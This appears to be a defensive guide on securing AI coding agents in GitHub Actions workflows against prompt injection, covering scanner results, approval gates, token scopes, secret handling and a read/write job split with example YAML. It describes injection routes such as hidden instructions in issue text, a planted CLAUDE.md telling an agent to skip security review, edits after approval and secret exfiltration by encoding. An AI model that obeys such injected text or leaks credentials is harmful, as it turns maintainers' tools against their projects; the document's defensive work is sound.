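| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7 |
| GitHub's AI Inference action | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4 |

The caller control probably explains only part of the large gap between top and bottom, because people also use these actions for different things. The AI Inference action sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, and many projects use it to summarise new issues. Of the 519 reports, 93 came from copies of a single GitHub template that did this unsafely before GitHub corrected it in February 2026. When Claude Code Action responds to mentions, it collects the comments itself instead of taking them from a prompt in the workflow file. TaintAWI may not detect that route, so Claude Code Action may also look better than it should.

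The stranger's text came from issue titles and descriptions in 429 of the 496 confirmed cases and from pull request titles and descriptions in 50, which fits the difference in access between the two events. The text could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label or comment, in 391 cases and a command or another tool in 307.

Of the 496 flaws, 343 were new, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new flaws, in repositories that seemed to be in use. They formally reported 85 of these, but the other 102 were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws.

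#### Would another scanner have found them?

Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Two look specifically for prompt injection, and the other two, Argus and CodeQL, trace untrusted data through workflows in general. The researchers told Argus and CodeQL which inputs were prompts, to give them a fair chance of finding the direct cases.

| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed cases found, out of 496 |
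|---|---|---|
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 |

TaintAWI's perfect score is partly an artefact, because the 496 cases are the ones it found itself, so no other tool could get credit for a flaw it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the researchers checked 400 alerts that the other tools raised and TaintAWI didn't, 100 from each tool, and found 13 real flaws. If that rate held for the rest of those alerts, TaintAWI would have missed somewhat under 200 flaws, and fewer if some were flagged by more than one tool.

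Its advantage is narrower than the table suggests. In 419 of the confirmed cases, the stranger's text influenced the agent's answer and a script then acted on that answer. The other four tools found none of these because they trace text only as far as the prompt. They each found between 66 and 78 of the 103 cases in which the text could steer the agent directly. A maintainer who already uses CodeQL may therefore catch many direct flaws if it can identify which inputs are prompts, but shouldn't expect it to detect a script that uses the agent's output unchecked.

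### Who starts the run and who wrote the text

A caller check, like GitHub's central actor rules, tests only who starts the run. If a maintainer asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, the check passes. The agent then reads the stranger's issue, and perhaps comments from other strangers, in a job that can change the code.

Trusted users normally run these tools on content that someone else wrote. Pipedrive's *Security*, a copy of OpenAI's notes in a fork of Codex Action, gives the example of someone with write access adding a label to an issue that another person created. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, an advisory on a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed in Claude Code Action, explains that an attacker had to open a pull request and then needed either an automatic trigger or a privileged user to run the action on it. With a caller check in place, the attacker had to wait for a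 maintainer to run the action, but maintainers routinely ask for reviews of pull requests.

When writing a condition, it is easy to confuse the person who triggered the event with the person who opened the issue. If a maintainer labels a stranger's issue, `sender` is the maintainer, but the issue's author association is the stranger's. A comment event carries two associations, one for the commenter and one for whoever opened the issue. A workflow that checks the issue opener's association by mistake would let any stranger command the agent on an issue a maintainer opened.

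The workflow must also tie the permission check and the text the agent reads to the same event. Otherwise, someone who would fail the check could add text to a run that a maintainer has already authorised. *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw of this kind, which Jha reported to Anthropic. There was no confirmed fix as of 24 August 2026.

Before passing text to Claude, Claude Code Action strips out HTML comments, invisible characters and several other places where instructions can be hidden. Anthropic expects attackers to find new hiding places, so its guide recommends reading the raw text first. A maintainer can also use `include_comments_by_actor` to list the people whose comments Claude may see, or `exclude_comments_by_actor` to block particular people's comments. If a person is on both lists, their comments are excluded.

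### Filtering the text by its author

GitHub Agentic Workflows takes this idea further with integrity filtering, which decides what the agent may read according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out five levels of trust, from highest to lowest:

- **Merged:** pull requests that the project has merged, and commits on the default branch.
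- **Approved:** content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository.
- **Unapproved:** content from past contributors and first-time contributors.
- **None:** content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history.
- **Blocked:** content from accounts that the maintainer has blocked by name.

The maintainer sets a minimum integrity level in the workflow file. With `min-integrity: approved`, for example, a maintainer can start the agent on a long discussion and it will see only the comments from trusted people. Other people's comments stay on the page for humans to read.

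The filter runs outside the model. When the agent requests an issue through GitHub's tools, a component called a guard attaches trust labels to each item in the response. Another component, the reference monitor, compares those labels with the agent's minimum trust level and removes any item below it before the agent receives the response. The design comes from Decentralized Information Flow Control, an established security model. Because the monitor only compares labels, GitHub could add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard.

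Author association sets an item's starting level, but a maintainer can make exceptions. A list of trusted users or bots, an approval label, or an emoji reaction from a qualified maintainer can raise the item to approved. A disapproving reaction overrides all of those, and blocking a user overrides everything. For example, a qualified maintainer could give a thumbs-up to the useful comments in a discussion and a thumbs-down to anything the agent shouldn't see.

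This closes much of the gap that a caller check leaves, and it does so without trying to recognise malicious wording, which attackers can always rephrase. But it has several limits:

- It judges authors and endorsements, not content. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments count as approved.
- It depends on author association, so it probably inherits that label's mistakes. An organisation member who can't write to the repository counts as approved, while a maintainer with private membership may count as unapproved.
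- GitHub enforces it on the agent's GitHub tools. Text that arrives another way, such as from a web page, would need a different control.
- It doesn't yet restrict where the agent may send private information.

Triage is again difficult. GitHub Next suggests a minimum of `unapproved` for labelling agents, which admits regular contributors and excludes first-time accounts with no history. A past contributor could still attack the agent, and a newcomer with a genuine bug report gets no label. If GitHub wrongly classifies first-time contributors as `NONE`, as Zed's developers suspect, the filter may exclude some of them too. The workflow logs everything it filters out, so a maintainer can start with a strict minimum, see whose reports the agent is missing and then lower it. Alternatively, a maintainer can keep the minimum high and add an approval label to each newcomer's issue, but the newcomer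 then has to wait for that approval.

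## When should a maintainer approve the run first?

GitHub has a built-in approval gate for pull requests from forks. When an outsider opens such a pull request on a public project, GitHub may hold the workflows until someone with write access has reviewed the change and approved the run. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, GitHub deletes runs that have waited for more than 30 days. Someone then has to trigger a new run, for example by pushing another commit.

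### Who has to wait

The project, or the organisation that owns it, picks one of three settings. The middle one is the default.

| Contributor | "First-time contributors who are new to GitHub" | "First-time contributors" (default) | "All external contributors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to GitHub, nothing merged here | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Established on GitHub, nothing merged here | Runs at once | Waits | Waits |
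| Outsider with one merged typo fix | Runs at once | Runs at once | Waits |

GitHub checks both the person who opened the pull request and the person who triggered the latest event on it, so a run can need approval even if only one of them is a newcomer.

People stop counting as first-time contributors once the project has merged one commit or pull request of theirs. As with `CONTRIBUTOR` status, a typo fix is enough, and GitHub warns that the fix can even be merged as part of someone else's pull request. Merging it shows only that a maintainer accepted the correction, so an attacker who can wait a week for a merge gets past the default approval requirement.

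The strictest setting closes this route, but it makes regular contributors with no formal role wait for approval every time. It exempts members of the organisation, including any without write access to the repository.

### A rule designed to stop cryptomining

GitHub introduced the rule in April 2021 because people were opening pull requests whose workflows mined cryptocurrency on machines meant for testing code (GitHub, 2021). Rising cryptocurrency prices had attracted more of these people, and GitHub's enforcement could block the maintainers' accounts. At first the rule covered all first-time contributors, and nobody could opt out. GitHub added more settings that July in response to maintainers' feedback.

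A cryptocurrency miner needs the project to run their code, so GitHub applies its approval requirement to the events that run the contributor's version of the workflow file: `pull_request`, `pull_request_review` and `pull_request_review_comment`. Approval doesn't give these runs access to secrets, so an approved AI reviewer will usually still fail because it has no API key.

Events that do supply the key start workflows without approval. GitHub confirms Cloud Posse's warning that `pull_request_target` workflows run regardless of the approval setting, and the setting doesn't cover `issues` or `issue_comment` either. It therefore protects the runs in which a misled agent could do the least harm. That made sense for stopping cryptocurrency miners, but it is almost the opposite of what is needed against prompt injection.

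Requiring approval helps more in two cases. The first is when an unprivileged `pull_request` run collects the material for a later workflow that has the key, and the later workflow starts only if the collecting run succeeds. Both then wait for a single approval. The second is when the project runs jobs on its own machines, where a stranger's code can do damage without any secrets from GitHub.

In April 2026, an attacker opened more than 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours, looking for projects that used `pull_request_target` unsafely. According to *Six Accounts, One Actor*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, fewer than 10% of the attempts succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects. Wiz credits approval gates for first-time contributors, among other controls, with protecting larger targets such as Sentry and NixOS.

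That seems to conflict with GitHub's statement that `pull_request_target` ignores the setting. The projects may have built their own gates, or the pull requests may also have triggered ordinary `pull_request` workflows, which GitHub does hold for approval. Wiz doesn't say which control stopped which attempt. The campaign is some evidence that combining several controls works, but it doesn't show that the built-in setting protects a privileged agent.

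### Putting the key behind a reviewer

A protected environment can hold an agent on any event, including a new issue. An environment is a named group of secrets and rules in the repository's settings. The maintainer creates one, requires approval from named reviewers, and stores the model's key there. The agent job then refers to it by name:

```yaml
jobs:
  review:
    environment: agent
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
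```

When the agent's job uses a GitHub environment with required reviewers, the job doesn't start or receive the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves it. The project's tests can run immediately in a separate job. GitHub's approval setting for pull requests from forks is less selective, because it delays the tests too.

Three mistakes would leave the gate open:

- The maintainer leaves a copy of the key among the repository's ordinary secrets, where a job without the environment can use it.
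- Nobody adds a required reviewer. The workflow file looks the same either way, so this has to be checked in the settings.
- The project relies on a rule about branches instead of a reviewer. An environment can limit which branches may use it, but since December 2025 GitHub has tested `pull_request_target` runs against the default branch. A rule that admits only the default branch therefore admits every stranger's pull request.

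A project that uses this gate with `pull_request_target` must also explicitly allow the event for that workflow file if GitHub's default block applies.

### Labels, and contributions that change after approval

A label gate starts the agent when someone adds an agreed label, such as `safe-to-test`. Adding the label takes a few seconds, and outsiders can't do it, so the label shows that someone with a role in the project approved the run. That person may not be a maintainer, because GitHub's triage role lets people add labels without write access. If only maintainers should start the agent, the workflow also needs to check the permission of whoever added the label.

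Software can add labels too. The attacker in the April campaign wrote code to find the name of a project's gate label and apply it to the malicious pull request. Wiz calls this dead code, since the stolen token would rarely have had permission to add labels. But an AI triage agent often has that permission, because labelling is its job. Its list of permitted labels should leave out any label that starts another agent.

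The larger problem is that a contributor can push new code after a maintainer has approved the old code. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, treats this as a high-severity flaw in both label gates and environment gates. An attacker submits a harmless change, waits for approval and then replaces it. If the workflow fetches the branch by name, it gets whatever the branch contains at that moment. The remedy is to fetch one commit by its SHA, an identifier that changes whenever the contents do:

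```yaml
# Unsafe: the branch can change after approval
ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.ref }}

# Better: the commit recorded when the event fired
ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
```

With a label, this fixes the commit at the moment the maintainer applies it. It doesn't help if the attacker pushed a new commit a few seconds earlier, while the maintainer was still reading the old one. Red Hat had a similar problem in OpenShift Pipelines, its CI product, where an administrator approves a test run by commenting `/ok-to-test`. Red Hat's *Mitigate the Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) race condition vulnerability* explains that GitHub's comment event doesn't include a commit SHA, so the software has to look up the pull request separately, and the code can change between the comment and the lookup. Red Hat added an option that requires the administrator to name the commit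 in the comment, so the approval covers only that commit.

Labels also stay in place until someone removes them, so a workflow that starts on every push and only checks for the label will run all later commits without review. The workflow should start only when someone adds the label, and the project should remove the label after each run.

GitHub's own advice is now inconsistent. CodeQL's corrected example uses `pull_request_target`, fetches the fork's commit by SHA and then runs a program from it. But current versions of `actions/checkout` block that fetch by default, and GitHub now says to override the block only after confirming that nothing will execute the fork's code. An agent that only needs to read the change can avoid the conflict by fetching the commit's text through GitHub's API, without a shell.

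#### Text has no commit

A commit SHA pins a pull request's code but not its title, description or comments, which people can edit at any time. An issue has no commit to pin. If the agent fetches the issue when it starts work, it may read text that the maintainer never saw.

Using the text stored in the event avoids this but creates the opposite problem for an environment gate. An attacker could open an issue containing an injection, which queues a run, and then edit the issue to look harmless. The approver would read the edited version on the page, but the agent would receive the original.

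A sensible workaround is for a small job, with no agent and no secrets, to save the exact text and commit identifier and show them in raw form on the run's page. The agent job waits for approval through the environment and uses only the saved copy. The approver then reads the same text as the agent, including anything a browser would have hidden.

### The automatic hold on suspicious runs

GitHub also holds any workflow run in a public repository if it identifies the run as potentially malicious, until a collaborator with write access approves it (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers don't have to configure this protection, which GitHub announced on 28 July. It isn't available on GitHub Enterprise Server.

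The collaborator has to approve the run in a logged-in web session. For ordinary fork runs, however, GitHub (2021) introduced a trial API that let software give the approval. The stricter rule makes sense given the attacks GitHub had in mind, in which someone uses stolen credentials to push a workflow that steals more credentials. If an API call were enough, an attacker whose stolen token had enough permissions might be able to approve the run too.

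TechRepublic notes that GitHub has not disclosed the detection signals, the thresholds or the expected rate of false alarms, so nobody outside GitHub can say how often the hold would catch an injected agent. It would probably do so rarely, because a malicious issue doesn't change the workflow file and the run starts as the maintainer designed it. The hold is an extra safeguard and doesn't justify dropping another control.

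### What the approver is deciding

All these gates protect the workflow only until someone approves the run, as Isbarov and colleagues note. Withholding approval prevents every attack they studied, because the agent never runs. Approval doesn't restrict what the agent can do or remove malicious content from the contribution, so an approved run is as exposed as one that started automatically. They studied fully automatic review, so they did not measure a success rate for approval. How well approval protects against injection depends on how often the approver notices that something is wrong.

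Approval is much more reliable against large numbers of pull requests. A person must approve each one before the agent runs, so even hundreds of padded pull requests a day add nothing to the project's model charges if nobody approves them.

GitHub tells approvers to open the list of changed files and be especially alert to changes under `.github/workflows/`. This is good advice against miners, but an AI agent can be misled by text anywhere in the contribution. Before approving an agent's run, a maintainer should look at:

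- The title, description and comments in raw form, including hidden HTML comments.
- Any new or changed file that an agent may load as guidance, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`.
- Files that run during a build or test. The April attacker hid commands in files such as `package.json` and `Makefile`, under the dull title "ci: update build configuration".
- Changes to workflow files, particularly requests for more permissions and downloads of unfamiliar code.
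- Who started the run, and whether the commit on the screen is the one the agent will read.

Careful reading won't catch every malicious instruction. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' tests, the pull request added a `CLAUDE.md` that told the agent not to comment on a certain kind of security code because a separate team reviewed it. A busy maintainer could easily mistake this for ordinary project documentation. It is better to refuse any outsider's change to such a file, whether or not the wording looks malicious, until a person has reviewed it separately.

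TechRepublic advises escalating unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue. Many projects have one maintainer and nobody to escalate to. That maintainer can leave the run unapproved and review the contribution by hand, since the project loses only the agent's output.

### Delay and fatigue

Under GitHub's original rule, an approval covers only the current commit, so each update to the pull request needs a new one. This is right for security but creates a lot of work. If a project receives 20 pull requests a week from people who need approval, and each contributor updates theirs three times, maintainers have to give 80 approvals. At two minutes each, which is not long for the checks above, that takes 2 hours and 40 minutes a week.

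Nearly all 80 will be harmless. A maintainer who has approved 79 ordinary changes will probably skim the next one, so the gate will add delay but little scrutiny. The strictest fork setting makes this worse by adding regular contributors to the queue. A project can reduce the load by running the agent once, when the contributor says the pull request is ready, instead of after every push. It can also require approval only for the agent and let harmless jobs start without it.

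Contributors may have to wait for approval again after each correction. Under the default setting, only newcomers face this delay, and they have the least reason to be patient. Someone who gets no test results for four days may well have moved on to something else. This is a good reason to prefer an environment gate on the agent job, unless the fork setting is needed for another purpose.

Requiring approval also removes some of the benefit of having an agent, because a maintainer who reads a change closely enough to rule out an injection has already done a good part of the review. Approval is worth the effort when the agent's task is long, such as writing a fix or tracing a bug through a large codebase.

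An agent should wait for approval if it reads content written by an outsider and can change code, run a contributor's code or use a valuable key. For pull requests, a maintainer's comment command counts as approval if the workflow ties it to one commit. Requiring environment approval as well mostly means the same person approves twice, unless the project wants a second reviewer. For the fork setting, "all external contributors" is the better choice on a project's own machines. The default is tolerable on GitHub's machines because those runs have no secrets.

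However carefully a project sets up its approval step, somebody will eventually approve a bad run. The damage will depend on what the agent's token and secrets allow.

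## What should the agent's token and secrets allow?

In many projects, nobody has ever chosen what the GITHUB_TOKEN may do. GitHub originally gave every workflow a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. In February 2023 it made read-only the default for new organisations and repositories, but older ones had to opt in (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). If a workflow file doesn't mention permissions, the permissive default sets eleven of the twelve scopes (GitHub's term for areas of access) to write, including code, packages, issues and pull requests (Kaschimer, 2026, *The GitHub Actions `permissions` Block*). An issue labeller added to an older project could therefore start with permission to push code.

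### Setting permissions for each job

GitHub (2021) introduced the `permissions` key to fix this. It can be set for a whole workflow or a single job. When the key is present, any scope it doesn't list gets no access, except `metadata` (basic information about the repository), which is always readable.

OWASP recommends an empty list at the top of the file, with each job then asking for what it needs:

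```yaml
permissions: {}

jobs:
  triage-agent:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
```

With this layout, new jobs start with no access. The drawback is that existing jobs without their own permissions list lose access immediately, so a script that posts test results may fail. It is also easy to leave out a scope. A job that lists only `issues: write` doesn't get `contents: read`, so it can't check out the code in a private repository. These mistakes show up on the first run, and the "Set up job" part of the log lists the token's permissions. The main risk is that someone in a hurry fixes the error by granting every permission.

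The workflow should limit the token's permissions even if it leaves the token out of the agent's settings. GitHub warns that an action can get the token through the `github.token` context when the workflow doesn't pass it on.

### The least that each task needs

An agent mostly needs to read, and a separate write job can hold the rights that change anything:

| Task | Rights the agent needs | Rights the write job can hold |
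|---|---|---|
| Label an issue | `issues: read`, plus `contents: read` if it looks through the code | `issues: write` |
| Review a pull request | `contents: read`, `pull-requests: read` | `pull-requests: write` |
| Propose a fix | `contents: read`, `issues: read` | `contents: write`, `pull-requests: write` |

**Labelling** can need even fewer permissions. If the workflow puts the issue's title and body into the prompt, as OpenAI's Codex labeller does, the agent needs none. It then can't search for duplicates or check whether the bug is in the code, which makes its labels somewhat worse. Applying the labels requires `issues: write`, which is broader than the task because GitHub has no scope for labels alone. A token with this permission can also post comments and close issues, and it works on every issue in the repository, not only the one that started the run.

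An agent **reviewing** pull requests with a `pull-requests: write` token may be able to approve them as well as comment on them. Houwing notes that such an approval used to satisfy a rule requiring approval. GitHub added a setting in 2022 to block these approvals but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. A project with an AI reviewer should disallow them, because a prompt-injected agent could otherwise give the approval that was supposed to come from a person.

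Turning that setting off also stops an agent workflow from using the GITHUB_TOKEN to open pull requests for its fixes. The workflow can instead push a branch, and a maintainer can open the pull request in a few seconds.

**Proposing a fix** requires the most powerful right in the table. `contents: write` lets a job push to any branch that the project's rules don't protect, and OWASP warns that an attacker with a write token could also alter releases. The `permissions` key can't limit this right to one branch, so branch protection has to require a human review before anything reaches the main branch.

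The agent itself doesn't need `contents: write` to write a fix. It can edit its temporary copy of the code, run the tests and hand over its changes as a patch. But without write access, it can't push a trial version to get results from the project's other workflows. This hardly matters for a small bug, though if a fix has to work on several operating systems, the agent may only be able to test it on one.

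### What a read-only token doesn't protect

Read-only access prevents changes to the repository, but the agent can still reveal what it reads. In a public repository, `contents: read` exposes little that a stranger couldn't download. In a private repository, it lets the agent read the whole codebase, and the agent may be able to send parts of it over the network or include them in a comment that the write job posts.

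The shorthand `read-all` is riskier than it sounds because it includes the scope for security alerts, which can describe unfixed flaws even in a public project. GitHub describes the shorthand as useful for inspection workflows, but a labelling agent doesn't need to read security alerts.

#### Other secrets in the job

The `permissions` setting has no effect on stored secrets. If a job also holds a key for publishing packages, an agent with a read-only token may still be able to steal that key.

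OWASP recommends giving a secret to the single step that needs it instead of the whole job. This keeps the secret out of the other steps' environment variables, but every step runs on the same machine, and a program with enough control of that machine can read the runner's memory. Keeping unrelated secrets out of the agent job is safer. A job that calls a shared workflow should name each secret it passes, because the `secrets: inherit` shortcut passes all of them.

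GitHub masks secrets in logs, but the masking largely depends on finding an exact match. GitHub says redaction isn't guaranteed if the value has been transformed, for example by Base64 encoding, and a prompt injection could get the agent to encode a secret this way. In November, GitHub (2026) added a second check, in public preview, which scans the logs of finished runs for known providers' key formats and raises an alert. The scan helps maintainers notice a leak sooner, but on a public project a stranger may have copied the key by then.

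#### Identity tokens

An OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity token proves to an outside service which repository and workflow a job belongs to. The service can then give the job temporary credentials, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent cloud key. A job can request a token only if it has the `id-token: write` permission, which even the permissive default leaves out.

GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows correctly explains that `id-token: write` does not let a workflow change the repository. The risk comes from the access an outside service grants in exchange for the token. If a cloud account accepts tokens from any workflow in the repository, an agent compromised by prompt injection could get the same access as the project's deployment job.

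A workflow can also exchange an identity token for GitHub credentials. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code Action can exchange one for a token belonging to Anthropic's GitHub App, which has its own permissions. Setting `contents: read` in the workflow file limits the GITHUB_TOKEN but not the App's token, so a maintainer who wants a read-only agent has to check the permissions of both tokens.

Identity tokens are still much better than permanent cloud keys for jobs that need cloud access. Mohler (2024) explains in *Securing GitHub Actions Workflows* that the cloud provider can grant or refuse access based on the organisation, repository, workflow or user. The provider's rule should name the deployment workflow, and the agent job should not have `id-token: write` unless its action depends on it. Without that permission, the agent can't inspect a live cloud system while tracing a bug, so a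 person or a separate job would have to collect that information first.

### The pull towards a personal token

Some tasks are impossible with the GITHUB_TOKEN, whatever permissions it has. It works in only one repository, so an agent can't use it to open a matching change in a related project. It also can't edit workflow files or look up organisation members, and the latter limit broke LangChain's check.

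A personal access token (PAT) stops these errors. A person creates it in their GitHub account, and the project stores it as a secret. A workflow that uses the token acts as that person and, depending on how they set up the token, may reach every repository they can change. The token also stays valid after the job ends.

The first compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, shows how a workflow with a modest task can end up with an overly broad token. A post in *Reviewing GitHub Actions workflows & tokens*, a discussion on the Julia programming language's forum, reconstructs the attack. Trivy had a `pull_request_target` workflow that commented on, labelled and assigned issues. Its developers knew the event was dangerous and had left a warning in the file. Then somebody moved a setup step into a separate file in the repository, which a pull request could change. An attacker changed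 that file, read the runner's memory and probably took an organisation-wide token that the workflow had used to assign reviewers.

The Trivy workflow didn't involve an AI agent, but the same lesson applies to triage agents because projects ask them to post comments, apply labels and make assignments. The workflow would have been less dangerous if a person had assigned reviewers instead.

Attackers can also use a stolen PAT to spread an attack from one project to another. In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a component that lists the files a change touches. Houwing traces that attack to an earlier compromise of another component, which most likely exposed the PAT of the tj-actions project's bot.

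If the GITHUB_TOKEN isn't enough, GitHub's documentation suggests creating a GitHub App and generating a token for it during the run. The App can have only the permissions the task needs, in only the repositories where it is installed, and its tokens are short-lived. However, the private key that generates them is a powerful secret and belongs in the write job. Setting up an App takes longer than pasting in a PAT, which is probably why people keep choosing the PAT, but an hour of setup seems worthwhile for any workflow that strangers can influence.

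### The token that checkout leaves behind

By default, `actions/checkout` saves the job's token on the runner so that later git commands can use it. The agent may then find a working token there even if nobody gave it one.

Up to version 5, checkout wrote the token into `.git/config`, a file inside the copied project. Versions 6 and 7 use a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. This helps if an agent can read only the project's folder. It also makes a workflow less likely to publish the token by accident when it uploads that folder. Houwing recounts that in 2024, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found tokens in build files from projects owned by Google, Microsoft and AWS.

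The move does little against an agent with a shell. Commands such as `git push` still work without asking for a password, so the agent can use the token without even finding the file. One line prevents checkout from leaving it there:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
  with:
    persist-credentials: false
```

Later steps then can't push, or fetch more code from a private repository, unless the workflow gives them a token. This hardly affects an agent that only reads a public project, but one that compares old branches of a private project needs the history before it starts. The checkout step can download the full history, though this slows the run.

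The line removes one convenient copy of the token. The token stays valid, and actions can request it through `github.token`, so the job still needs narrow permissions.

### The model's key

A maintainer can't remove the key that gives the agent access to its model, because the agent can't work without it. Putting the key in the agent's environment takes one line, but an agent with a shell can then read it.

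GitHub aims to give agents in Agentic Workflows no access to secrets, so it puts a proxy between the agent and the model. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated part of the machine, and the proxy runs in a second container that holds the model's key. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which uses the key to connect to the model provider and returns the answer. A successful injection can make the agent print every variable and file it can see, but the key isn't among them.

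GitHub also had to hide credentials elsewhere on the runner while keeping the installed compilers, interpreters and other tools that coding agents need. It gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files, but covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness, since a hidden folder may contain something the agent needs.

A maintainer could build a similar proxy for another agent, but it has to be kept separate from the agent. An agent with administrator rights on the same machine may be able to read the proxy's memory. For a small project, using a product with a built-in proxy probably makes more sense than maintaining one.

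Some projects can avoid storing a model key, because Agentic Workflows, like Copilot CLI, can run on the GITHUB_TOKEN (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). GitHub says the job needs the `copilot-requests: write` permission and the organisation pays for the model directly.

| Source of model access | What an injected agent could steal | What the project gives up |
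|---|---|---|
| Key in the agent's environment | A key that works until someone revokes it | Nothing |
| Key in a separate proxy | No key, unless it escapes its container | A simple setup, and some access to the machine |
| GITHUB_TOKEN with `copilot-requests: write` | At most a token that expires with the job | The choice of provider; it also needs an organisation with Copilot |

None of these arrangements prevents an agent hijacked by prompt injection from wasting money during its run. A proxy protects the key from theft, but it still forwards the agent's requests.

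#### A separate key with a limit

The agent should have a key that nothing else uses. The bill for that key then shows what the agent costs, and a maintainer who suspects the key was stolen can revoke it without shutting down the project's other services.

A spending limit caps the loss from both theft and padded requests. At the $1.11 per padded pull request that Isbarov and colleagues measured, a $50 monthly limit would cover about 45 of them. An attacker can also use the limit to switch the agent off, because once the money is spent, nobody gets a review until the next month or until a maintainer raises the limit. For a volunteer project, that interruption is much better than an open-ended bill. A maintainer should check that the provider's limit blocks requests, since some limits only send a warning.

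Rotating the key, which means replacing it on a schedule, limits how long a stolen key works if nobody notices the theft. With monthly rotation, a stolen key works for about 15 days on average and 30 at most. That is still plenty of time to run up charges, so the spending limit matters more. If a key appears in a log, the maintainer should replace it immediately and delete the log.

### Scoped secrets are late

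GitHub still controls access to secrets fairly coarsely. Any workflow in a repository can use a repository secret by referencing it, and GitHub warns that anyone with write access can effectively read all of the repository's secrets. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub promised scoped secrets, which a maintainer could tie to a particular branch, environment or workflow file. A new or modified workflow would not receive the secret. GitHub also planned to separate the right to manage secrets from the right to change code.

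The roadmap scheduled a preview of scoped secrets in three to six months, by September at the latest, and general availability at six months. Scoped secrets weren't among the changes that GitHub (2026) listed in July as shipped, and there was no sign of a launch by early December. Other parts of the roadmap have arrived, including workflow execution protections. In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of lockfiles, which fix the exact versions of a workflow's components. Scoped secrets may just be late, but a project shouldn't plan around them yet.

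Even when they arrive, they will only partly solve the problem for agents. They would stop other workflows from using the model's key, but the approved workflow would still receive it, and so would an agent running in that workflow without a proxy.

Until then, an environment offers some of the same benefit, even without a required reviewer. Environments used to create a deployment record on every run, which cluttered the history of projects that only wanted somewhere to keep a key. According to Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, a workflow can now avoid this by adding `deployment: false`:

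```yaml
environment:
  name: agent
  deployment: false
```

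## How can the job that reads be separated from the job that writes?

If the agent's token is read-only, something else has to make the changes. The usual arrangement puts two jobs in one workflow:

1. The agent job reads the issue or pull request with a read-only token.
2. It returns a small structured request, such as a list of labels in JSON, a text format that programs can parse.
3. The write job, which contains no AI, checks the request against rules that the maintainer wrote.
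4. The write job makes the changes that pass and discards the rest.

On GitHub's machines, each job gets its own runner and its own token, so even an agent that takes full control of its runner can't reach the write job's token. Two steps in a single job lack this protection because they share a machine and a set of permissions.

The split protects only the power to write. An agent can still leak whatever its own job holds, including the model's key.

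### A worked issue labeller

This example adapts the Codex labeller that Wang and colleagues reproduce:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  suggest:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      answer: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - id: agent
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
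          allow-users: "*"
          prompt: |
            Choose labels for this issue: bug, question, feature or docs.
            Return only JSON, for example {"labels": ["bug"]}.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}

  apply:
    needs: suggest
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/github-script@v8
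        env:
          ANSWER: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.answer }}
        with:
          script: |
            const allowed = ["bug", "question", "feature", "docs"];
            const asked = JSON.parse(process.env.ANSWER).labels;
            const labels = allowed.filter(x => asked.includes(x)).slice(0, 2);
            if (labels.length > 0) {
              await github.rest.issues.addLabels({
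                ...context.repo,
                issue_number: context.issue.number,
                labels
              });
            }
```

The `suggest` job runs the agent, and the `apply` job does the writing. Most of the security comes from a few lines of the script.

The script takes the issue number from `context.issue.number`, which GitHub fills in from the event, so the agent cannot choose which issue gets the label.

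The script goes through the maintainer's list and keeps each label that also appears in the agent's answer, so every label it sends to GitHub is one the maintainer typed. The `slice(0, 2)` at the end of that line keeps at most two labels.

The script reads the agent's answer from a variable, `ANSWER`. Pasting `${{ needs.suggest.outputs.answer }}` directly into the script would allow ordinary script injection, with the agent's text as the source instead of a pull request's title. The example also runs no shell commands, so the answer can't be executed as part of one.

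If the answer isn't valid JSON, the script stops with an error and adds no labels. This will occasionally happen for trivial reasons, such as the agent putting a polite sentence before the JSON, but leaving an issue unlabelled is better than having the script guess what the agent meant.

Wang and colleagues advise against pasting the issue's title and body into the prompt. They suggest passing only the issue number and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the maintainer's instructions separate from the contributor's text, but the agent still reads that text and now needs a tool and `issues: read` permission to do it. Either version seems acceptable for a labeller whose write job checks everything.

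### A hostile answer, traced through

Suppose a stranger's issue contains instructions and the agent follows all of them. The write job would treat the answer like this:

| In the agent's answer | What the write job does |
|---|---|
| `safe-to-test`, a real label that starts another workflow | Drops it, because it isn't on the list |
| The number of someone else's issue | Ignores it, because the script never reads that field |
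| All four permitted labels | Applies only `bug` and `question`, the first two on the list |
| A shell command in place of a label | Drops it, because it matches nothing on the list |
| `docs`, for a report of a serious bug | Applies it |

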